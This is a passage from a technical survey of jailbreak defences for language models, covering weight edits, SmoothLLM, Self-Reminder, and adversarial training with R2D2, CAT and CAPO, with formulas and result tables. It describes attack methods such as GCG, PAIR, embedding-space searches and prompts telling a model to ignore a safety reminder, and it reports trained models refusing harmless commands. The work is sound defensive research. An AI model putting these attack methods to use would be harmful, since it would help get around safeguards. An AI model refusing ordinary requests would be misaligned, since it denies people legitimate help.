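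Normally each position in a prompt holds one token. The relaxation lets a position hold a mixture, such as 70% of one token, 20% of another and 10% of a third, and the model receives the same mixture of their embeddings. Gradient descent can then adjust the proportions smoothly. If a step gives proportions of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, which is not a valid mixture, the method moves to the nearest valid one by subtracting 0.1 from each number and replacing negative results with zero, which gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A further projection concentrates each mixture on a few tokens. To get back to text, the search picks the token with the largest proportion at each position, and it keeps the best text found so far.

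This works well as an attack. On Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, Geisler and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 87% in 60 seconds per prompt, compared with 83% for GCG. If it is used as the inner search for max-min training, an edit that withstood every mixture would also withstand every real prompt, because every real prompt is a special case of a mixture. But the edit also has to defend against mixtures that nobody can type, which leaves less of the permitted change for defending against realistic attacks.

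The third method, Point-Wise Constrained Regions, works on the model's internal vectors. It edits the MLP layers, the parts of the network that transform each token's vector using large matrices of weights. For each layer $l$ it solves

$$\min_{\delta^l}\; \|\delta^l\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|o^{(l)}(x;\theta+\delta^l) - c_i\big\| \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The vector $o^{(l)}$ is the layer's output on the jailbreak prompt $x$, and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the embeddings of forbidden concepts. The limit applies to each concept separately, with the prompt fixed. Here $\varepsilon$ is the minimum allowed distance between the layer's output and a forbidden concept, whereas in the other two methods it caps the change to the weights.

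### The smallest change for one concept

The smallest edit has a formula when there is a single forbidden concept $c$. Suppose the layer maps an incoming vector $h$ to $Wh$, where $W$ is its weight matrix. The residual $r = Wh - c$ points from the concept to the output. If its length is at least $\varepsilon$, the weights can stay as they are. Otherwise, we add to $W$ the smallest matrix $\Delta$ for which $\|r + \Delta h\| \ge \varepsilon$, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

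1. The edit moves the output by $u = \Delta h$. The new distance from the concept is at most $\|r\| + \|u\|$, so $u$ must have a length of at least $\varepsilon - \|r\|$. Moving directly away from the concept achieves this with the shortest possible step, $u = (\varepsilon - \|r\|)\,r/\|r\|$.
2. A matrix of size $\|\Delta\|$ can move the output by at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|h\|$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The edit therefore has a size of at least $(\varepsilon - \|r\|)/\|h\|$.
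3. The matrix $u h^\top/\|h\|^2$ has exactly that size, and multiplying it by $h$ gives $u$. It is therefore the smallest edit:

$$\Delta^\star = \frac{[\varepsilon - \|r\|]_+}{\|h\|^2}\;\frac{r\,h^\top}{\|r\|}.$$

For example, take $h = (1,2)$, $r = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The residual has length 0.5, so the output is 0.5 too close to the concept. With $\|h\|^2 = 5$, the formula gives

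$$\Delta^\star = \frac{0.5}{5}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.06 & 0.12\\ 0.08 & 0.16\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $h$ gives $(0.3, 0.4)$. The new residual is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, as the limit requires.

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche get the same formula from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a solution to a constrained problem normally has to satisfy. Those conditions alone don't prove that the edit is the smallest, because the permitted region, everything outside a ball, is not convex. For example, an edit that moves the output through the concept to the opposite side of the ball, leaving a residual of $(-0.6, -0.8)$, also satisfies them, but the inequalities above rule it out because it is three times as large.

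The formula is fast because it involves no search and no training steps, but it relies on the layer's output being linear in the edited weights and on $h$ staying fixed. Editing an earlier layer changes the $h$ that a later layer receives, so someone editing several layers has to recompute $h$ as they go.

Moving a layer's output away from a concept also doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid the corresponding word. Language models usually score a candidate word by taking the dot product of its vector with an internal vector. If a concept is at $(1,0)$, a layer's output is $(1.5, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula moves the output to $(2,0)$, which is the required distance from the concept. But if the concept's vector is also the word's scoring vector, the score rises from 1.5 to 2, and the edit makes the word more likely. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether edits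 reduce forbidden output in practice.

### Several forbidden concepts

With several concepts, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche apply the formula in a loop:

1. Compute the distance from the layer's output to every forbidden concept.
2. Stop if every distance is at least $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, pick the closest concept, whose limit is the most violated.
3. Compute the single-concept edit for it, multiply the edit by a damping factor $\alpha$ and add it to the weights.
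4. Repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Picking the closest concept means finding the worst case over the list, as the epigraph form suggests. The pointwise method therefore also has an inner search, but this search is exact and takes little compute because it only compares distances to a short list of vectors.

The loop doesn't always find an edit that satisfies every limit. Suppose the layer's output is a single number, now at 0.5, with forbidden concepts at 0 and 1.5 and a required distance of 1. Repairing the violation at 0 moves the output to 1, which is too close to 1.5. Repairing that violation moves it back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats, even though any output below −1 or above 2.5 would satisfy both limits. In a real layer, with thousands of dimensions, the output can usually move away from both concepts in another direction. But the loop can still reach its maximum number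 of rounds with violations remaining, and even when it succeeds, the separate repairs may not add up to the smallest overall change.

### Effects on other prompts

An edit computed for one prompt changes the model's response to others. If another prompt produces the incoming vector $h'$ at the edited layer, the output moves by

$$\Delta^\star h' = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|^2}\,u.$$

The effect depends on how much $h'$ overlaps with $h$. In the example above, a prompt with $h' = (2,-1)$ has no overlap with $(1,2)$, so its output does not move. A prompt with $h' = (2,1)$ gets 80% of the original shift, or $(0.24, 0.32)$. The edit may therefore protect against reworded jailbreaks that produce a similar vector, but it may also disturb ordinary requests that produce one. It can also push an output towards the forbidden concept. If the prompt with $h' = (2,1)$ had a residual of $(-0.6,-0.8)$, its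 distance from the concept would fall from 1 to 0.6, below the limit.

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche define the edit for a given jailbreak prompt, and they don't report testing edits on prompts other than the ones used to compute them. They report average times per test case, which suggests that they computed a new edit for each one. If so, the results show that an edit can block a jailbreak the defender already has, but not whether it would block others.

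Choosing a separate edit for each prompt is also much easier than max-min, which needs one edit that works for all prompts. Suppose the edit is a single number $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The loss on harmful output, which the defender wants to be high, changes by $\delta$ on prompt A and by $-\delta$ on prompt B. With separate edits, the defender can choose $\delta = 1$ for A and $\delta = -1$ for B, and both losses rise by 1. With a single edit, one loss can rise only if the other falls, so max-min leaves the weights unchanged. Max-min would look useless in this comparison, even though both methods solved their problems perfectly.

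### SmoothLLM and Self-Reminder

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche compared the pointwise edit with two published defences, neither of which changes the weights. One, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), makes several copies of a prompt and randomly alters a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or safe, and the defence returns one of the answers from the majority. If 80% of altered copies fail to jailbreak the model, a vote over ten copies gives a safe answer 99.4% of the time.

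SmoothLLM works because optimised suffixes often fail when a few characters change. With character swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The defence is weaker against attacks that rephrase the request in ordinary language, such as PAIR, where the success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4. Each copy also requires another run of the model, and altering the prompt can reduce the quality of answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues largely avoided this loss with a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote indicates that it is safe.

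Self-Reminder is simpler still. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) wrapped each user's message in instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content. Across 580 combinations of jailbreak prompts and malicious instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT, but only from 86.7% to 69.6% on Vicuna, whose training had put little emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values it refers to. Performance on ordinary language tasks changed little, although accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 72.9% to 69.0%.

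Such instructions can still make a large difference to newer models. In *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, a safety prompt cut unsafe outputs from the 70-billion-parameter version by more than two-thirds. Adding a prompt takes almost no extra compute, so a method that edits weights should at least work better than that.

### Reported results

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Gemma 2B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche attacked them with the method of Geisler and colleagues, using HarmBench and a custom "obedience" dataset of 100 forbidden words, most of them violent, such as "bomb", "murder" and "torture". The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last three columns are versions of Self-Reminder with different tones.

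| Dataset and model | No defence | Pointwise edit | SmoothLLM | Basic reminder | Warning | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Llama | 11.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 30.0 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 28.5 |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 22.0 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| Custom, Llama | 60.5 | 5.5 | 30.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Custom, Mistral | 90.0 | 36.5 | 61.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 |
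| Custom, Gemma | 85.3 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 89.0 |

Attacks succeed least often against the pointwise edit in five of the six rows. The exception is Llama on the custom dataset, where two versions of Self-Reminder do better. The edit's advantage is largest on Mistral and Gemma, where reminders help less, but about a third of the custom dataset's attacks on those two models still succeed with the edit. On the same dataset, attacks on both models succeed slightly more often with the praising reminder than with no defence, although Xie and colleagues found that praise worked slightly better than other tones on ChatGPT.

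Rezkellah and Dakhmouche give no sample sizes or error ranges. A single pass over 100 words can only produce whole percentages, as in the Self-Reminder results on the custom dataset, but the pointwise figure for Mistral is 36.47%. The columns may therefore come from different numbers of attempts or from averages over several runs. With about 100 attempts per method, chance could explain the gap between 5.5% and 2.0% on Llama, but probably not the gap between 36.5% and 61.0% on Mistral.

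The researchers also measured how often each protected model refused and how long the defences took per test case. They did not time Self-Reminder because the time it takes is negligible.

| Model | Refusals: pointwise | Refusals: SmoothLLM | Refusals: Self-Reminder | Seconds: pointwise | Seconds: SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100.0% | 87.5% | 24.3% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| Mistral | 26.7% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 17.3 | 40.2 |
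| Gemma | 97.4% | 10.0% | 36.9% | 10.4 | 11.6 |

On Mistral, SmoothLLM produces more refusals than the pointwise edit. The edit is faster on all three models, though only slightly on Gemma. SmoothLLM's running time grows with the number of copies, which the paper doesn't report, so SmoothLLM could be faster with fewer copies. A defender who could reuse an edit would only have to compute it once, whereas SmoothLLM takes extra time on every prompt. If each prompt needed a new edit, editing would add 10 to 20 seconds per prompt.

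To measure unlearning, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche compared the models' perplexity on forbidden text before and after the edit. For a sequence of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$th token given the text before it. A higher number means that the model finds the text less likely.

| Model | Custom, before | Custom, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
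|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.5 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Mistral | 8.6 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Gemma | 8.8 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 18.2 |

Perplexity rises modestly in every case. The largest increase, Mistral's from 8.6 to 13.7, means that the typical probability of a token in the forbidden text falls from about 12% to about 7%. By comparison, a model guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. The edit makes the forbidden text less likely but falls well short of the stated aim of making a vocabulary unreachable. Part of the increase could also reflect general damage to the model, since perplexity on ordinary text was not measured.

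Changes in perplexity don't match changes in attack success either. On the custom dataset, the edit removes 91% of successful attacks on Llama but raises perplexity by only 19%. On Mistral, it removes 59% of successful attacks and raises perplexity by 59%. The edit probably protects Llama more by triggering refusals than by making it forget the words, since the edited model refuses every time.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

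Rezkellah and Dakhmouche say that their attack success rate measures only whether the model produced an exact word or sentence. A model that describes how to build a bomb without using the forbidden wording would count as safe, and a refusal such as "I can't help you build a bomb" could count as a successful attack. HarmBench's own judge doesn't work this way, so these percentages aren't comparable with standard HarmBench results.

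The figures for Mistral show how much this measure can miss. The edited model refuses in 26.7% of cases, and attacks succeed in 5.9% or 36.5%, depending on the dataset. So in at least 36.8% of cases, the model neither refuses nor produces the exact forbidden text. Those answers could be harmless, nonsensical or harmful in different words, and the published measures don't distinguish between them.

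The experiments also don't test harmless requests or general ability. A model that refuses everything would get the same results as the edited Llama, which had a 0% attack success rate on HarmBench and a 100% refusal rate. The edit may be more selective than that, but the results don't show it. The omission is more serious because the forbidden words include "justice", "discipline", "judgment" and "sentence", and a model that avoided them would struggle with questions about law or grammar.

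The pointwise objective does little to prevent this sort of damage. It keeps the change to the weights small, but a small change can still greatly affect ordinary answers, and the objective has no term for their quality. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* uses a different constrained formulation that pushes the model towards uniform guesses on the material to forget while preserving its performance on the material to keep.

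Rezkellah and Dakhmouche also don't report running a new attack on the edited weights, although the edit for a jailbreak prompt comes after the attack. Robey and colleagues call attacks adapted to the defence the gold standard for evaluation. They attacked a version of SmoothLLM that allowed gradient-based search, and these attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG. Xie and colleagues tried jailbreaks that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding reminder, and the defence generally still worked. Without a similar test, the pointwise edit's lower attack success rates may partly reflect the attacker having no chance to adapt.

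These problems are common in the field. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

### The missing max-min figures

There is less evidence that the pointwise method outperforms max-min than that it outperforms SmoothLLM. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche write that both Towards Safer Regions and the max-min method "barely improve over the unprotected baseline", but the table they cite, which covers the custom dataset, has no column for either method. The timing table also omits them, so the paper gives no figures to support its claims that the pointwise method performs better and needs less compute than these two. The third version of the paper, dated 16 October 2025, still lacks these figures.

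The claim that max-min needs more computation is plausible even without measurements, because max-min has to run a gradient search over prompts and then update the weights, probably many times. The performance claim is harder to assess because the two methods use different sets and different measures of harm. Max-min also caps the size of the edit, whereas the pointwise edit can grow as large as its limits require. The paper gives no values for the cap, but if it was tight, max-min may have failed because it could not change the weights enough.

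The choice of $\mathcal{X}$ could also explain a poor result. For almost any token, a search over all prompts will find some that make it likely, including harmless ones that ask the model to repeat it. An edit that succeeded on the worst of these would have to stop the model from following harmless instructions. A small edit can't do that, and a defender wouldn't want it to. A fairer max-min test would restrict the search to harmful requests and disguised versions of them.

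For the same reasons, the result is weak evidence about full adversarial training, which averages over prompts instead of targeting a single worst one and sets no fixed limit on how far the weights can move. Researchers who apply it to language models typically train towards complete refusals and include ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. The max-min edit has a fixed size limit, a loss based on a few tokens and no data from ordinary use. R2D2 and CAT, which trains on perturbed embeddings, are much closer to what developers would use, and their published results include figures for both robustness and utility.

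## Worst-case training on tokens and on embeddings: R2D2, CAT and CAPO

R2D2, CAT and CAPO date from 2024, but researchers still build on them. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, add a term to CAT's objective and prove, for a simplified model, that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) traces newer methods, including MixAT, to CAT and CAPO. MixAT adds token attacks to the embedding attacks. R2D2, CAT and CAPO all run an inner search for a damaging version of each harmful prompt, then average the loss over prompts. They differ mainly in where they search and how they keep the model useful.

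### R2D2's search over tokens

GCG is too slow to run from scratch at every update of the weights. Mazeika and colleagues therefore let the attacks persist from one update to the next. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each pairing an attack prompt with the harmful answer it targets. An update has three steps:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model, continuing from the last version of the attack.
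3. Compute the loss on the improved attacks and on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.

R2D2 resets 20% of the pool after every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied. A test case that was never reset would receive about 110 search steps over the run's 500 updates. The attacks adapt as the model changes, but five steps at a time are unlikely to find the worst suffix for the current weights.

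Let $\hat x$ be the attacked prompt, $y$ a fixed refusal and $\hat y$ the harmful answer. Fu and Wang write R2D2's objective in essentially this form:

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid \hat x) + \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat y\mid \hat x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term, the toward loss, makes the refusal more likely, and the second, the away loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term is a utility loss on $D_u$, the UltraChat collection of ordinary conversations, where $y$ is the normal answer. Without it, a model can lower both safety losses by refusing everything.

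Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way in 16 hours on eight A100 processors. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which rephrase requests in ordinary language and so differ most from the attack used in training. The researchers concluded that training might need to include several kinds of attack.

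### CAT's search over embeddings

Searching over embeddings takes much less compute than searching over tokens, and language researchers were already doing it before jailbreaks became a concern. ALUM, a 2020 method by Liu and colleagues, penalises a model when a small shift in its embeddings changes its predictions, and it finds the shift with a single gradient step. Applied to BERT, an early language model, it raised the score on a reading test from 88.5 to 90.8 and on an adversarial version of the test from 54.0 to 60.4. A BERT model trained for about as long without perturbations reached only 89.6 and 56.2. ALUM improved both ordinary performance and robustness, but the adversarial test measured robustness to misleading passages, not to attempts to extract forbidden text.

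Xhonneux and colleagues adapted embedding attacks to jailbreaks. Their method CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and the safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Look up the prompt's embeddings and compute the gradient, which shows how to shift them to make $\hat y$ more likely. Move every coordinate by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that helps:
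$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^t)\big).$$
3. If the shift for any token is longer than $\epsilon$, shorten it to $\epsilon$. Repeat the last two steps until the search has taken ten steps.
4. Hold the shift fixed and update the weights, so that on the shifted prompt the safe answer becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations, with seven of them for each harmful prompt.

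For Mistral 7B, $\epsilon$ was 5% of the average length of a token's embedding. The objective that the weights minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) + \tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

CAT's away loss is $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer, and R2D2's is $-\log(1-p)$. The choice matters once the harmful answer is unlikely. The slope of R2D2's loss with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at a probability of 1%, so training hardly lowers the probability further, whereas the slope of CAT's loss is always 1. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's loss in their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

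However, $\log p$ has no lower limit, and in early experiments the away loss tended to dominate training until the model stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore clamp both safety losses, which almost removes a loss from the objective once it falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is usually −5 for the away loss (a probability of about 0.7%) and 0.5 for the toward loss (about 61%).

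If training applies the clamp to each prompt separately, CAT comes close to using pointwise constraints. Each harmful prompt then has a fixed limit on its loss under attack, and every unit above the limit adds a fixed penalty. Boero and colleagues showed that capping the multipliers of pointwise constraints has the same effect. But CAT has no multiplier that rises while a prompt's loss stays above the limit, so the loss on difficult prompts may remain above it.

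### CAPO's reference model

CAPO, the other method from Xhonneux and colleagues, uses no ordinary conversations. It starts from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, and applies it to prompts under attack. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, serves as a reference. CAPO minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\Big(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right], \qquad h_\theta = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

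The quantity $h_\theta$ measures how much more the trained model favours the safe answer under attack than the original model did without one. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h_\theta$ is 2, which multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the safe answer was half as likely as the harmful one under the original model, the target makes it about 3.7 times as likely under attack. The squared loss also penalises exceeding the target, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original and refusing everything.

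Because this target is relative, CAPO requires an improvement on each prompt but sets no common level of safety. If the original model assigned a harmful answer 1,000 times the probability of the refusal, the harmful answer would still be about 135 times as likely after CAPO met its target. A pointwise constraint with a fixed limit would require the largest change on the prompts where the original model most strongly favored the harmful answer.

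### The cost of the inner search

A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes gradients. Each GCG step uses one backward pass to propose 512 candidate edits and 513 forward passes to evaluate them. Each step of the embedding search needs one pass of each kind. Xhonneux and colleagues give these costs, with times measured for Mistral 7B on one A100:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
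| Forward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per adversarial example | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Seconds per update of the weights | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

They put the total at 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 552,960 for CAPO, a 299-fold reduction. They assume R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 harmful prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight test cases each. With the latter numbers, R2D2's attacks would need about 10.3 million passes, or 19 times CAPO's total. Running times suggest a larger reduction. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours, while CAPO's 360 updates would take about 19 minutes at 3.2 seconds each. The reduction is large by all three estimates, but its exact size is uncertain.

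These figures weaken the argument that worst-case training takes too much compute. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche's pointwise edit took about 17 seconds per test case on a Mistral model. If each prompt needs its own edit, the total editing time would exceed that of a full CAPO run after fewer than 70 prompts, although the hardware may have differed.

### Robustness and utility

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the methods on five small open models, using 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and its judge. The last three columns are attack success rates. "Harmless" is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages except MT-Bench scores, which are out of ten.

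| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B, original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
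| Mistral 7B, original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

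The paper's table labels the Zephyr CAT row "CAPO", but the text and training settings identify the method as CAT. The text also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% instead of 60%.

CAT and CAPO, which train against shifted embeddings, greatly reduced the success of GCG, although neither used GCG suffixes in training. Protection against PAIR varied by model. CAT cut PAIR's success from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr but only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral, and it made no difference on Phi-3. The perturbation limit was 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.05 for Mistral, which may explain part of the difference between those two models. CAPO did better than CAT against PAIR on both models where Xhonneux and colleagues tried it, though only by one prompt on Gemma.

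Each rate is based on only 40 requests, so one successful attack changes it by 2.5 percentage points. A model with no successful attacks in 40 attempts could still have a true rate of about 7%. The larger differences are too large to be chance, but the table can't show that a model is safe on the rare prompts that pointwise constraints are meant to cover.

The researchers also tried a simple adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompt to the target model. It always succeeded against the original Phi-3 but never against the versions trained with CAT and CAPO. But the embedding attack broke every model once they removed the limit on the size of the embedding shift. The training had protected a region around each prompt, and anyone with access to the weights could search outside that region.

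MMLU scores fell by less than four points, but conversational ability fell more. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51 with CAT, slightly below R2D2's 5.74. Gemma's score fell by more than a point with either method. Compared with R2D2, CAT takes much less compute and makes Zephyr more robust to PAIR, but it still makes the model worse at ordinary conversation.

### Refusals that standard tests miss

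MMLU can miss refusals because evaluators usually leave out the chat template, the markers that identify the input as a conversation. ARC, a test of school science questions, is even less likely to reveal refusals because the evaluator compares the probabilities of the listed answers without having the model write a reply.

To measure the effect, Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template switched on. None of the original models they tested refused any. R2D2 refused 308 (5.4%), and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217 (3.8%). The other CAT models refused 20 or fewer, and the CAPO models at most two. R2D2 and the Zephyr CAT model differed much more on the 40 harmless requests, where R2D2 answered 42.5% and the CAT model 99%.

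The wording of the training data probably explains many of these refusals. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" as well as a command to explain bomb-making, but it answered both when they began with "Could you please". When the researchers rewrote the harmful requests politely, 12.5% succeeded against R2D2 and none against Zephyr trained with CAT, though the judge missed some harmful answers.

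A model that refuses all commands can achieve a low safety loss on every harmful training prompt without recognising harm. Replacing the average loss with a pointwise constraint would not prevent this, because refusing all commands also satisfies the constraint on each prompt. So the training data must also include harmless commands that the model has to answer.

### How much the search contributes

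CAT and CAPO change the training data, the loss and the prompts at once, so the gains might not come from the search. Xhonneux and colleagues checked this by training with the same preference loss on unperturbed prompts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3, a change of one prompt in each case. CAPO, which includes the search, cut it by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3. Negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, also gave almost no gain.

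This is evidence against relying on a limit at the original wording of each prompt. The experiment used an average loss without multipliers, so it does not show whether pointwise constraints would do better. But a model that already refuses a prompt's original wording satisfies the limit before training, so training has little to correct.

The search may not need many steps. With one step instead of ten, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the full search. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. The researchers ran only GCG in this test, and an earlier result on images is a reason for caution. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with one-step attacks. It finished with 94% accuracy against one-step attacks and 1.5% against ten-step attacks. A similar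 failure in a language model might appear only under a stronger embedding attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ on Gemma. They measured robustness by the loss that GCG reached, where a higher loss means the harmful answer was harder to elicit. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.5, this loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 38%. MMLU questions have four options, so the most robust setting, $\beta = 0$, had reduced the model's score to about chance level.

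Their main text reports that a larger perturbation size $\epsilon$ brings more robustness and less utility, as one would expect, but their appendix reports the opposite. In both accounts, some settings leave the model with no useful ability. A comparison between worst-case training and constraints could therefore favour either one, depending on how carefully the researchers tuned these numbers.

### Different losses for attacker and defender

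In a strict min-max problem, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, so the game is zero-sum. R2D2, CAT and CAPO are not zero-sum, because their search only makes a particular harmful answer more likely, while training adjusts the weights to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely.

Suppose CAT's search can choose between two perturbations. Under A, the harmful answer has probability 10% and the refusal 60%. Under B, the probabilities are 8% and 1%. The search chooses A because the harmful answer is more likely there, but the combined safety loss, before weighting, is −1.8 under A and 2.1 under B. The search therefore does not select the perturbation that is worse for the defender's objective, and a low loss on the chosen attack gives no upper bound on the loss under other allowed perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate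 attack on the refusal, but left it for future work because of the extra computation.

The mismatch also affects the gradient. When the weights change, the best attack changes too, but CAT treats the attack as fixed during the update. In a smooth zero-sum problem with a unique worst perturbation and an exact search, the gradient is still correct, because a small change in the attack has no first-order effect on the loss it maximises. When the attack and the weight update use different losses, the omitted effect is generally not zero.

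In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) differentiate through the steps of the attacker's search, so that the defender anticipates the attacker's response. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, their method scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier adversarial method. They aimed to improve performance on ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that the same change would help against jailbreaks.

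Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should have different losses. Training usually replaces the quantity of interest, such as whether a classifier makes an error, with a smooth loss that is at least as large. The defender can safely minimize this upper bound because doing so limits the error, but an attacker who maximizes it may cause no error at all.

An example with ten classes illustrates their argument. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 11% and no other class more than 10%. The classifier is still right, but its loss is high, at $-\log 0.11 = 2.2$. Another perturbation gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, which makes the classifier wrong with a loss of only 0.7. An attacker maximising the loss would choose the first perturbation and miss the successful attack.

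The remedy is for the attacker to maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means an error, so if the largest margin over all perturbations and wrong classes is negative, no attack exists. The defender still minimises the usual loss.

On CIFAR-10, this method and standard adversarial training were about equally robust at their best points, with 45.7% and 46.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack. By the end of training, standard adversarial training had fallen to 39.9%, while this method was still at 45.4%. These results support the claim that the method keeps robustness more stable during training better than they support the claim that it raises peak robustness. Robey repeats the argument in his thesis.

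The margin has no direct equivalent for jailbreaks. A classifier has a short list of wrong answers, but a language model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. An attack that raises the probability of one fixed reply may miss a prompt that elicits the same instructions in other words. An objective closer to the attacker's goal would need a judge to evaluate the model's answer.

### AdvGame

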